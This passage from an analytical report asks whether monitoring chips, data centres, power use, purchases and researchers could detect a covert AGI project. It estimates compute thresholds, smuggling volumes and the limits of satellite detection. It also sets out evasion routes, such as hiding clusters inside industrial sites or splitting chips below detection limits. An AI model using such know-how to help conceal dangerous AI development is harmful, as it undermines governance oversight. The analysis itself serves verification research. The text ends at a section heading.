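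Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, now guesses about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. In his article for Epoch AI, he warns that such trend lines are often fitted to only a handful of models and have sometimes produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. Developers can also tune models to do well on the tests used for the comparison.

The most recent controlled measurement is much lower. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. The compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 1.57 a year, and better data contributed more than better methods. They did no post-training. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, so they would have missed gains that appear only in large models.

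A well-known hobbyist project, nanochat, suggests a similar rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, reports that it matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, while nanochat costs $73 for three hours on eight H100s. Byrnes attributes roughly a sixfold saving to cheaper hardware, which leaves a saving of about a hundredfold over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year.

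The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. Eight H100s can perform about 10²³ operations in a year, 1,000 times fewer than a run of 10²⁶ requires. If the compute needed to match such a run falls tenfold a year, the gap closes in three years. A cluster of 1,000 H100s falls short by a factor of only eight.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Wait for 1,000 H100s | Wait for eight H100s |
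|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han's small experiments | 4.6 years | 15 years |
| 3-fold | Central figure of the 2024 study | 1.9 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 11 months | 3 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI's higher figure | 6 months | 1.7 years |

Training would then take up to another year. The fastest rates probably overstate what a small group could achieve, because they come from companies with excellent data and large models to distil from. Eight H100s also have only 640 gigabytes of memory in total, which may be too little to hold the model.

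According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while a Llama model that was no better took 31 million. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but if it is right, 1,000 similar chips could train such a model in just under four months, and eight would need 40 years. A group with 1,000 chips is therefore already a realistic concern, at least for repeating what the most efficient developers did two years ago. A group with eight probably is not, unless the faster estimates are right or it starts from somebody else's model.

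### Why catching up is not the same as leading

While a small group catches up with an old model, the leading developers keep advancing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 per cent more performance each year. A group with a fixed budget therefore falls behind in compute by a factor of about 3.4 a year. Published improvements in methods do not close that gap, because large developers can use them too.

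Catching up is also easier than leading. A follower knows the result is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on the output of stronger models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that models with small budgets eventually catch up as long as some progress is shared across the field, though it acknowledges that secret methods and private data could slow them considerably.

Whether a model behind the frontier is dangerous depends on how it could be used. A model that matches the frontier of three years ago is of little use to a state seeking a decisive advantage over its rivals. But a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon can still do so after better models appear. Systems that can do AI research are also a concern, because a group that built them could use them to develop more capable ones.

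An international halt would stop the frontier of AI development from advancing, so a group that caught up with it would be level with everyone else. A halt that also restricted research would make catching up slower. Barnett thinks controls based on computing power would probably become unworkable if progress continued until a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

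### A method that needs very little compute

All of these projections assume that AGI will come from something like today's language models, but Byrnes doesn't think it will. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models lack a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that the human brain has, and that somebody will eventually discover how it works. He expects the resulting AGI to need about one gaming graphics card for both training and running, though he thinks researchers would in practice use something like ten H100s.

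His main evidence is the human brain. Its basic design is compact enough for the genome to specify, yet it let people invent farming, science and computers without being redesigned for each task. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the amount of computation in a human brain as an upper limit on what AGI needs. Estimates differ widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has suggested much less, while a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was orders of magnitude higher.

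Byrnes also thinks that once such a method first looks relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence would take very little further work. He guesses between zero and 30 person-years, spread over two years at most. Once people knew the method, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it. He concludes that governments would gain only slightly from knowing where all the giant data centres were and what code they were running.

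Byrnes concedes that very profitable ideas rarely go unnoticed for years, which is a reason to doubt that such a valuable method is still undiscovered. But he points out that some do, such as putting wheels on suitcases. He expects language models to help with the search only in the way that other research tools do. If they play a large part, the companies that can run the most of them have the best chance of finding the method first.

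In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Ryan Greenblatt says he expects the method to arrive in a weaker form first. Developers would combine early versions with language models and run them on enormous clusters to make up for their inefficiency. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a much larger cluster would have a system that automated big parts of AI research. He notes that today's language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but still took many years to develop.

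Another commenter argued that evolution works through small useful steps, so the brain must consist of many separate improvements, each useful on its own. Byrnes replied that a copy of the brain might still do nothing impressive until nearly all the parts were in place.

Greenblatt's account seems more likely to me than Byrnes's because large developers have strong reasons to try a promising method at scale. The brain shows that some efficient method is possible, but not that people can find it using a small machine. If Greenblatt is right, an agency that watched the large developers closely could learn about the method before small groups could use it. But Byrnes's scenario is hard to rule out, and no search based on chips or buildings would help much against it.

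### What isolation costs a group

A group behind an air gap cannot read new papers as they appear, rent chips, or use other companies' models over the internet. Losing online access to papers matters least, because staff can carry copies in after a short delay.

For an isolated group, being unable to rent chips is a bigger loss. At nanochat's prices, eight H100s cost about $24 an hour, so a connected group can do most of its work on a small machine and rent a large cluster for a month when an idea looks good. An isolated group has to own enough chips for its biggest experiment, which makes it larger and easier to notice.

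It also cannot consult the strongest closed models or use their answers as training data, so it has to rely on the models it holds. The leading open models are only about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so one fits on a portable drive. Holding one in memory would take at least 13 H100s uncompressed, and fewer if the group compressed it. Good datasets are just as portable. Patel and Han found that improvements in public data from 2019 to 2025 reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and a group could get that whole gain by copying the data once.

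An AI system able to do research is the most important thing the group could bring in from outside. Barnett warns that such a system could produce rapid algorithmic progress just by running, without a large training run. The group would need fewer scientists and depend less on outside ideas. The cost of running AI models is also falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, for open models, better methods alone cut the price of reaching a given score on a test of difficult science questions about threefold a year. A group that kept importing new models could therefore run more AI researchers on the same chips.

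Those automated researchers would still need to test their ideas, and the chips they needed would already be busy running the researchers themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better methods improve AI only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, a sealed group would accumulate ideas that it could not use. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, finds the argument suggestive but the evidence for it shaky, and thinks automated researchers might find ways around the shortage of compute.

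Isolation is therefore less of a handicap than a shortage of chips. A state project with thousands of air-gapped chips would lose some outside help but could still run serious experiments. A dozen people with one machine would not have enough computing power, even with a good internet connection.

### What would settle the question

It would help most to repeat the work of Gundlach and of Patel and Han at 10²² or 10²³ operations, which would show whether the slow rates of improvement found in tiny models also apply at the scale of a realistic small cluster. If efficiency doubled each year, eight H100s would take ten years to come close to matching a 10²⁶-operation run, compared with three years if it grew tenfold each year. Experiments on post-training are just as necessary, because there is too little public data to estimate how fast it is improving.

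Developers know how much computing power they use on failed ideas and on checking successful ones at scale. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out, and a government could ask the companies in its own country. If published experiments used only a small fraction of the total computing power, his eight-chip result would be much less alarming.

A more direct test would be to give a capable team a small cluster, a fixed library of papers and open models, and a year without outside help. Success would show that small isolated groups are a serious concern, but failure would be weaker evidence that they are not, since another team might have had a better idea.

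Byrnes's argument would gain a lot of support if a system unlike a language model, running on a few chips, did useful intellectual work that language models could not do. But he estimates that such a system might appear less than two years before superintelligence, or in the same week.

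## What chips, buildings, power and money reveal

A cluster of AI chips needs electricity, money and space roughly in proportion to its size. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the server, network and cooling about double that. Scher and Thiergart's figure for 100,000 H100s works out to 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists about 200,000 chips and 300 megawatts at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's usual allowances for servers and cooling give about 1.6.

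The table below uses 1.5 kilowatts. Its costs are based on Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, which covers chips, buildings and land. Its floor space is based on plans for a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, which allow 100,000 square metres for 100 megawatts. A gigawatt can power about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

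| H100s | Power | American homes using as much | Cost | Floor space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 kilowatts | 12 | $360,000 | Part of one rack |
| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | 1,500 | $45 million | Up to 1,500 m² |
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 150,000 | $4.5 billion | About 150,000 m² |
| 500,000 | 750 megawatts | 750,000 | $22.5 billion | About 750,000 m² |

The estimates in the floor space column are the roughest. A thousand H100s fill only 125 servers, which would fit in a large room, and a tightly packed large site would need less land than Ajman.

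Newer chips do the same work on less power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100e and that its computers draw 237 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100e. It projects 904,000 H100e on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. Chinese chips are much less efficient. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts each.

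If cooling and other overheads add 30 per cent, a cluster of 100,000 H100e would draw about 57 megawatts at the 2028 Omaha rate and about 270 megawatts at the Horinger rate. A covert Chinese project using Chinese chips would therefore have to hide a far larger building than one using smuggled American chips.

### Counting chips from factory to owner

Each AI chip uses some of the world's limited supply of advanced wafers, fast memory and packaging capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each the four leading chip designers use, and these amounts limit how many chips they could have had made. *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or shipped. Epoch AI then divides the total among owners, and since October 2026 it has also used customs records to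 work out which countries the chips went to. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself.

In principle, a gap between the number of chips made and the number located would reveal a covert project, but public researchers cannot locate most of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that its database of data centres covered 46 per cent of global AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. On the central estimate, more than 8 million H100e are at sites the database does not list, presumably nearly all of them in ordinary commercial data centres.

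The gap is partly due to limited effort. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* put coverage at 15 per cent in November 2025, so a small non-profit group tripled it in about a year, and a large agency should be able to do much better. China is harder to cover. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the American government has a credible secret estimate, but does not assume so.

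### What smuggling shows about chip records

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Sellers, customs officers and prosecutors have spent four years trying to keep specific chips out of one country, and their record is the best available evidence of how well anyone can track chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought AI chips into China with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's. If the top of the range is right, most of China's AI compute was smuggled.

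The estimate blends two calculations. The first starts with chips outside China that prosecutors or journalists believe were diverted. These total nearly 300,000 H100e, about nine-tenths of it from two cases. Epoch AI lowers this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, giving a median of 530,000. The second starts with dealers inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the likely number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), does the same for 2025 with wider ranges, and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. Its median is 700,000.

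The most uncertain number is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the share for chips. Two earlier estimates of the total smuggled are fairly close to Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, and ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took part of its method from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

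The main problem for an agency looking for a covert project is the width of the range. Its ends are 1.3 million H100e apart, enough for 13 clusters of 100,000. Most smuggled chips probably go to ordinary businesses that want to use AI. One $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances was so large that Nvidia's rules required an on-site inspection. Another dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A group could therefore build a 1,000-chip cluster from four or five orders of normal size.

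#### Missing chips at Megaspeed

Sellers can check where their chips have gone, as Nvidia did with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are mostly recent models, with the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, enough for a frontier training cluster.

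Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that chips often sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them, and that Megaspeed did not seem to want Nvidia to look in all the boxes (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia then stopped selling to the company. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

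Huang had earlier said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). But at the hearing he told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a long supply chain in which the smuggling happens several buyers down the line. If the manufacturer has trouble tracking its own product, a foreign agency will usually have more trouble doing so.

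#### Purchases that leave a paper trail

Public records can reveal very small purchases. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found procurement records for at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, at Chinese universities and research institutes from July 2025 to January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

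C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that a state institute under China's industry ministry bought four A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for a communications platform. In another example, Shanghai Maritime University asked for bids to supply two chips of a different restricted type for remote control of a container terminal. Such chips were often one item in a large order covering many products.

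Records can therefore reveal purchases as small as two chips, but the institutions that made these purchases published their tenders and had no strong reason to hide them. The $13.4 million of shipments is also far smaller than the $2.5 billion of servers in the largest American smuggling indictment, and C4ADS says that its totals almost certainly understate the trade. Procurement records are a good way to learn what openly run laboratories own, but they would reveal a covert project only if someone made a mistake.

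#### Trackers and location checks

American authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers. *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025) summarises a Reuters report that the trackers were typically in the packaging of servers from Dell and Super Micro, and that some were the size of a smartphone. The authorities used them only on selected shipments already under investigation, to build cases against smugglers. A tracker can show where a shipment goes, but somebody must first suspect the shipment, and a tracker in the packaging may not stay with the chips once they are installed.

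A location check built into the chip could cover every chip sold. In the most discussed version, a computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, and in practice nearer, because signals travel more slowly in cables. This is precise enough to show whether a chip is in Singapore or Shanghai, but not which building it is in.

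Engineers have shown that location tracking works on H100 chips, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). Reuters reports that Google already tracks the chips in its own data centres. Nellis and Martina report in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that Nvidia has also built location verification for its chips. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether its products contain back doors, and Nvidia denies that they do.

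American law does not yet require such checks. The Chip Security Act would require them and has support from both parties, but it was still before Congress in December 2026. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* explains that chipmakers could choose any workable method, including site visits, and would have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up somewhere other than its declared location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* stresses, in answer to critics, that the bill does not require a means of disabling chips remotely.

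Chips behind an air gap could not answer a message from outside, but the lack of an answer would still give the seller a reason to ask the buyer where they are. A check built into new chips would not cover the millions already sold, and American rules do not bind Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei. Huawei's output is small for now. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

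### Finding and measuring data centres

A large cluster needs a building, and researchers have become good at measuring such buildings once they know where to look. Epoch AI usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or someone else's database. For example, after the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of one county for freshly cleared land. They found likely buildings and confirmed them by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana.

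Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, stand on the roof or around the walls. Backup generators stand in a row beside the building. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid. Permits often also list the owner's name, the number of generators and plans for later buildings.

To estimate the site's size, the researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans. They use specifications for hundreds of cooling products to work out roughly how much heat a unit of a given size can remove. Nearly all the electricity computers use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity indicates the power supply. To get the number of chips, they divide that power by what one chip of the likely type needs. At one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts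 of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

Epoch AI's estimates are usually close when it can check them. Its estimates of cooling capacity fell between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value, and it thinks that four in five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. However, it adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, so its errors at an unfamiliar site are probably larger. It once mistook one cooling system for another and estimated a Microsoft building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was far too high. A standard Amazon building can house tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious external fans.

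#### Chinese and Emirati sites

Outsiders could track progress at Horinger, a large site in China. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, after an official ceremony. Epoch AI determined that the first building started operating in June 2025, because coloured smears in the image showed that the fans were turning. It later used water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside as further signs of activity. An agency watching from the first clearing would have had 20 months' notice before the first building started operating.

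But Huawei and the local government were not hiding Horinger. They held a ceremony, and a local announcement about the completion of another building helped Epoch AI estimate when that building would open. The Horinger results show that satellites can follow a Chinese site whose location is public, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone would have found an unannounced one.

The owner of the Ajman site announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but satellite images from that month showed that parts of the foundations were still missing. The steel was only nearing completion in August. At Colossus, xAI had permits for 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs taken in spring 2025 showed 35. In both cases, the images were used to check what a known owner had declared, as inspectors would do under a treaty.

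#### Searching without a starting point

The Federation of American Scientists' study is much less hopeful about finding a data centre without prior leads. It says ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to this because even a very large data centre may look like any other big building. The detection methods work best on data centres above 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller ones can sit inside existing offices or industrial buildings with no distinctive equipment visible. Epoch AI also warns that it misses obscure sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of computing power.

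A large agency can afford the photographs. Prices start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one pass over the whole of China would cost around $140 million at the cheapest rate. Most of the work is in deciding what the photographs show. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings big enough for a 100-megawatt cluster, and five of them contain one. A method that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the harmless buildings would produce about 1,000 false alarms and at most five real finds. According to the Federation of American Scientists' study, automatic detection is still mostly conceptual, because it would need many training images and a way to distinguish data centres from other industrial sites.

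An agency would also need to check known data centres, since a secret project could use part of one. China had 633 large data centres in 2023, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). The agency could keep a file on each, but it would still have to find out who was using the chips.

### Heat, electricity and the problem of disguise

Heat sensors can narrow the search, because a working data centre releases about as much energy in heat as it uses in electricity. The commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can distinguish details 3.5 metres across. According to the Federation of American Scientists' study, this should reveal warm roofs, chillers and substations, though the federation has not tested it on data centres. Heat is more useful for telling an empty building from a busy one than for working out what happens inside.

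Electricity records could help more. Wasil and colleagues describe getting them by stealing data from the grid operator or placing meters on the grid. In Memphis, the local utility published the positions and capacities of the substations that served Colossus, so no spying was necessary. A closed country would not publish this for a secret site, and a project with its own power station might draw little from the grid. Epoch AI finds that data centres with their own power almost always connect to the grid eventually, but its evidence comes mainly from commercial sites, whose owners have no reason to avoid the grid.

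The most serious objection to all these methods is that a state could put its data centre inside an existing industrial site. Wasil and colleagues list putting it in a power plant, building it underground and hiding its cooling among the possible ways to evade detection. Heavy industry already has large buildings, substations, cooling equipment and guards, so a cluster there would add little that is visible.

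How well this works depends on the cluster's share of the complex's power use. In a complex that normally uses 1,000 megawatts, a 150-megawatt cluster would add 15 per cent. An analyst who knew how much metal or chemical the complex produced might notice that it was using more power than that output required. Economists have similarly used China's energy consumption to question its official growth figures. A 1.5-megawatt cluster would add only 0.15 per cent, well within normal variation, and no outside measurement of power or heat would detect it.

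Cankaya's *Are you secretly training AI?* argues that a state may be able to mask one sign of a large site, but that several signs together make it detectable. The argument is theoretical, and it is strongest when each sign needs a separate disguise. A working factory would explain the building, the heat and the power line, so these three satellite and grid signals may provide little more evidence than one. But a factory has no obvious need for 100,000 AI chips, so a record of their purchase would lead an analyst to look at the site again.

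### Customs records, bank reports and large purchases

Countries record their trade separately, so an analyst can compare what one reports sending with what the other reports receiving. Epoch AI compared Malaysia's and China's records and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI servers, priced as in the largest American indictment, it would amount to about 180,000 H100 equivalents.

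This gap came to light because Chinese customs officers recorded the goods when they arrived. A government that wanted to hide a project could keep its imports out of the published figures, leaving only the exporting country's records, which can also be suggestive. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $3.4 million in March 2023. The figures could not show whether Malaysia was building data centres or passing the servers on.

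Banks can also report suspicious payments. Wasil and colleagues give the example of an American bank whose report in the early 2010s exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Governments could ask banks to flag purchases of AI hardware in the same way, though shell companies can hide the real buyer. C4ADS traced a network of owners behind Megaspeed, which had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, but could conclude only that the owners may have ties to China.

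A mismatch between a buyer and its purchases often reveals more than the payment itself. In the $2.5 billion case, American prosecutors allege that the intermediary had no capacity to store or use the servers it was ordering. Anyone who compared the orders with the company's buildings could have seen a problem. Even so, the public indictment came long after the American government put a hold on shipments to the company. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* says that existing laws make it difficult to collect detailed data on smuggling.

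Spending is a good sign of a very large project. A cluster of 100,000 H100s costs about $4.5 billion, which few private buyers can spend without lenders, investors or regulators learning of it. A state can pay its own builders from a secret budget, so a foreign agency would mostly see what the state buys abroad. Smaller projects are harder to detect this way, since eight chips cost about as much as a house, and a 1,000-chip cluster, at $45 million, is an ordinary purchase for a university, a hedge fund or a mid-sized company.

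### Where the traces run out

Satellite images, heat and power use become unreliable for detecting data centres below a threshold somewhere between 50 and 100 megawatts. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 37,000 H100e of the Huawei chips used at Horinger, 67,000 H100s, or 175,000 H100e at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028. As chips improve, these methods will therefore miss projects with more and more computing power, unless the frontier grows at least as fast, as it has so far. Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which implies that the largest has more than a million H100e.

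A competent agency would thus probably notice a project that needs a frontier-sized cluster in one place, though it might see only a large building with no known purpose. If the same chips were spread in small groups across many sites, each site would fall below the detection limit. The agency would then have to rely on purchase records, and its success would depend on how many chips a state could keep out of them. The Megaspeed case suggests that a seller can lose track of 50,000 chips for a long time, even if it eventually notices.

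A cluster of 1,000 chips is already a realistic concern, and the only promising traces it leaves are the purchase and the people involved. Searching physical and financial records for a group with eight chips is close to hopeless. An agency would learn of such a group from a published tender, a careless supplier or an informer.

### What a blind test would show

Nobody has published a fair test of these methods. Epoch AI checks its estimates on data centres it has already found, which shows how well it measures them but not how many it misses. The smuggling estimates depend on an assumed detection rate because the number of undetected cases is also unknown.

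A government could run a better test at home, because it can ask its own companies where their chips are. It could choose 200 clusters ranging from 100 to 100,000 chips, including some in old factories and shared buildings, and mix them with several thousand ordinary industrial sites. Separate teams would then search for the clusters, one using only satellite images, one also using heat and grid data, and one using customs and financial records as well. The test would measure the share of clusters found at each size, the number of false alarms per find, and how much each source adds. If the teams found most of the 10-megawatt clusters, a treaty could rely on distant monitoring much more than its designers now expect. If they missed many at 100 megawatts, relying on agencies without inspectors would be hard to justify.

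As a simpler test, sellers could pick 1,000 exported chips at random and locate each one. If 30 were missing, the true share of missing chips would probably be between 2 and 4 per cent, a much narrower range than any present estimate of smuggling. Some buyers would refuse the checks, as Megaspeed did, so the auditors would need to count refusals separately.

Both tests would overstate how well the methods detect a covert state project, because the companies in the sample would not have spent years preparing to deceive a foreign agency. A low score would show that the methods fail even when nobody is trying to hide, but a high score would not show how well they work against a determined state.

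## Tracking the people who could build it

A project too small for satellites to find still needs people who know how to train a large model. In a passage that Carrigan quotes, Bostrom thought an agency could identify "most capable individuals with a serious long-standing interest" in AGI research without much difficulty. His claim doesn't cover people who took up the subject recently. Even with a complete list of AI researchers, an agency would still have to work out which of them, if any, had joined a secret project.

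In 2014 few scientists admitted to an interest in AGI, so that interest was a useful clue to who might build it. Several of the largest AI companies now say openly that they are trying to build it, and they employ thousands of people. The researchers are easier to identify as a result, but too many people are now interested in AGI for that interest to be a useful clue.

### How many people there are to watch

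Scher thinks tens of thousands of people matter to frontier development. The number ranges from thousands, if only the technical staff of the leading companies count, to tens of millions, if all software engineers do. The counts behind this range come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper adds up the contributors that six developers named in papers and announcements about their models, from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and gets 2,708. It raises this to about 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough detail to count.

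The number of people essential to building AGI may be much smaller. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

The choice of group changes the task completely. The last column below assumes that one analyst can follow 50 people properly.

| Group | Approximate number | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
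| People Luan would trust with a frontier budget | Under 150 | 3 |
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | 5,000 | 100 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | 1,400 |
| Employees of the main chip-industry companies | 1 million | 20,000 |
| Professional software developers | 47 million | 940,000 |

A large agency could monitor the first two groups with ordinary methods. For 70,000 people, software would have to do most of the monitoring, and analysts would review only the alerts. Following 47 million would mean mass surveillance of a whole profession, and nearly every alert would be false. For the chip industry, the drafters suggest watching companies instead of individuals, since a small group of rogue engineers would struggle to build its own chip factory.

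Tracking a short list of people takes few resources, but a project might not need anyone on it. The DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 199 authors. A secret project could reach that size by recruiting one in every 350 people who attend the big conferences, without taking anyone from a leading company.

### Making a watch list

An analyst would start with people whose work is already public, such as researchers who have published important papers, contributors named in reports on new models, and speakers at AGI conferences. The analyst would then add their co-authors and former students, followed by inventors named on patents and scientists with research grants. Software can do much of this, because journals, patent offices and funding bodies publish names and employers in fairly regular formats.

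Deciding which records belong to the same person is tedious. Two scientists may share a name, and one scientist may appear under several spellings, especially when journals write Chinese names in Latin letters. An email address or a regular co-author is often enough to tell whether records belong to the same person. A mistake can merge two people's records and put an innocent person under suspicion.

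Career histories show who works where and who used to work together. Job advertisements can reveal what an employer intends to do before it has published anything. Patent applications are less timely because most patent offices publish them only after 18 months, and a government can keep one secret for much longer. American agencies have placed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography.

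Once the list exists, the analyst watches for changes. Several specialists might move to the same town, or a chip expert and an expert in training AI models might both join a company with no product. Most such changes have innocent explanations, so the analyst then checks satellite images or purchase records, or finds someone who knows the people involved.

### A trial on Chinese laboratories

Hannas, Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to build such a system for China in *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022). They wanted to use only public material, much of it in Chinese, to find out who was taking what steps towards general AI. They knew of no similar public-source system in any democracy.

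They began with about 30 organisations, ten for each of three routes to general AI: machine learning, brain-inspired research, and links between brains and computers. They chose each organisation for its standing, published work and declared aims. Some stated their aims explicitly. The Chinese company Horizon Robotics had opened a "General AI Lab" in California and advertised for scientists with the words "Our mission is to build artificial general intelligence".

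They added three groups to this list: Chinese speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors found through keyword searches of Chinese journals. They confirmed the scientists' employers from email addresses and put everyone into a database that could link people by location, shared papers and citations.

Hannas and colleagues also compiled a list of search terms in English and Chinese, including "transfer learning", "recursive self-improvement" and the names of selected scientists. They meant to keep the list to between 100 and 200 terms and run them regularly against the database, a large collection of scholarly papers, and news and web pages. Software would flag the matches and human linguists would check them. They thought that anyone who expected data science alone to be enough had never worked with real data from a rival country.

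Hannas and colleagues counted Xiamen University as a success. An earlier survey of AGI projects had dropped it after a project there ended in 2011. Searches in 2021 found a new AI institute, professors who wrote about AGI, and 93 papers co-written with staff at the technology company Tencent. But they did not find an active AGI programme, and dismissed this as probably "a distinction without a difference". That judgement is too generous, because an agency that treated an interest in AGI as evidence of a project would have to investigate most large universities.

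The researchers say they failed to recognize the significance of openly available information about AI research in Wuhan. One school at Wuhan University published more AI papers in Chinese journals than any other institution in 2015, and ranked second in 2020 with 1,249. Two scientists at another university in the city received grants of $10.2 million and $2.8 million, when the average in the same data was about $116,000. The researchers left both grants out of their totals because they were unusually large, and gave them no further thought. In May 2021, the city opened an AI computing centre, and a state institute and Huawei announced plans for a "general artificial intelligence platform" there.

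Hannas and colleagues' list of ten machine-learning organisations also did not include High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek in 2023. They never said the list was complete, and in 2022 High-Flyer was known mainly for trading shares. But it is a good example of the kind of group an agency most needs to find, one with money, chips and able engineers but little academic record of pursuing AGI.

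The study was a small pilot, and its authors thought that 11 people could run a working version. A larger team would probably have noticed Wuhan, where the evidence was plentiful and public. It might still have missed High-Flyer, because searching for papers and statements about AGI is a poor way to find people who have not yet published any.

### When scientists stop publishing

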